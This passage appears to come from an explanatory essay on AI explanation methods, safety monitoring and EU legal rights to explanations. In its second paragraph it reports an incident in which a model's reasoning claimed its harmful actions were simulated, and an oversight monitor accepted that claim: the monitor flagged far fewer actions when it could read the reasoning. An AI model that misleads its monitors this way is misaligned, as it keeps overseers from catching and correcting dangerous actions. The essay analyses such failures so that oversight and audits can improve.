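The transcript contains about 1,880 actions. Estimating a stability rate for each to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, would take 562 runs per action, or about 1.1 million in total. A large company could perhaps do this, but the results would cover only the path the model took. They also wouldn't show whether an action was harmful, since that depended on whether the systems were real. And the attributions would probably give much of the weight for each action to the model's own earlier text, which wouldn't explain how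 the attack began.

Certificates may be more useful for the monitor, a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. A monitor gives a yes-or-no answer about a fixed text, and most certificates cover that kind of output. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The monitor, too, had accepted the claim in the reasoning that everything was simulated. An overseer could routinely run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigate whenever the answer changes.

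### What laws and audits ask for

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, which Steptoe says includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

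Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method, an error bound or a test of faithfulness. Its starting date is also unclear. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment has since postponed many of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have kept its original date. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so people may be unable to use the right until December 2027.

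Data protection law already requires something closer to faithfulness. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The ruling, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires a concise and intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied", so a plausible account of how such systems usually work would not be enough.

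A proof of sufficiency with several hundred features would hardly be concise. But credit models often use only a few dozen columns, and the smallest explanations for additive models averaged about 4 to 6 features, so a lender could offer a short explanation with a proof. A counterexample showing which change would have reversed a refusal would also help the customer challenge it. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Customers couldn't verify the proof themselves, so a regulator with access to the model would have to.

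These legal rights concern decisions that have already affected someone, so they don't require a company to look for triggers that nobody has used. An outside investigation can go further. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, covers the four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. The terms Anthropic describes don't mention feature attributions. For attacks that unfold over hundreds of actions, freedom to choose which records to examine is probably more useful than a certified explanation of any single action.
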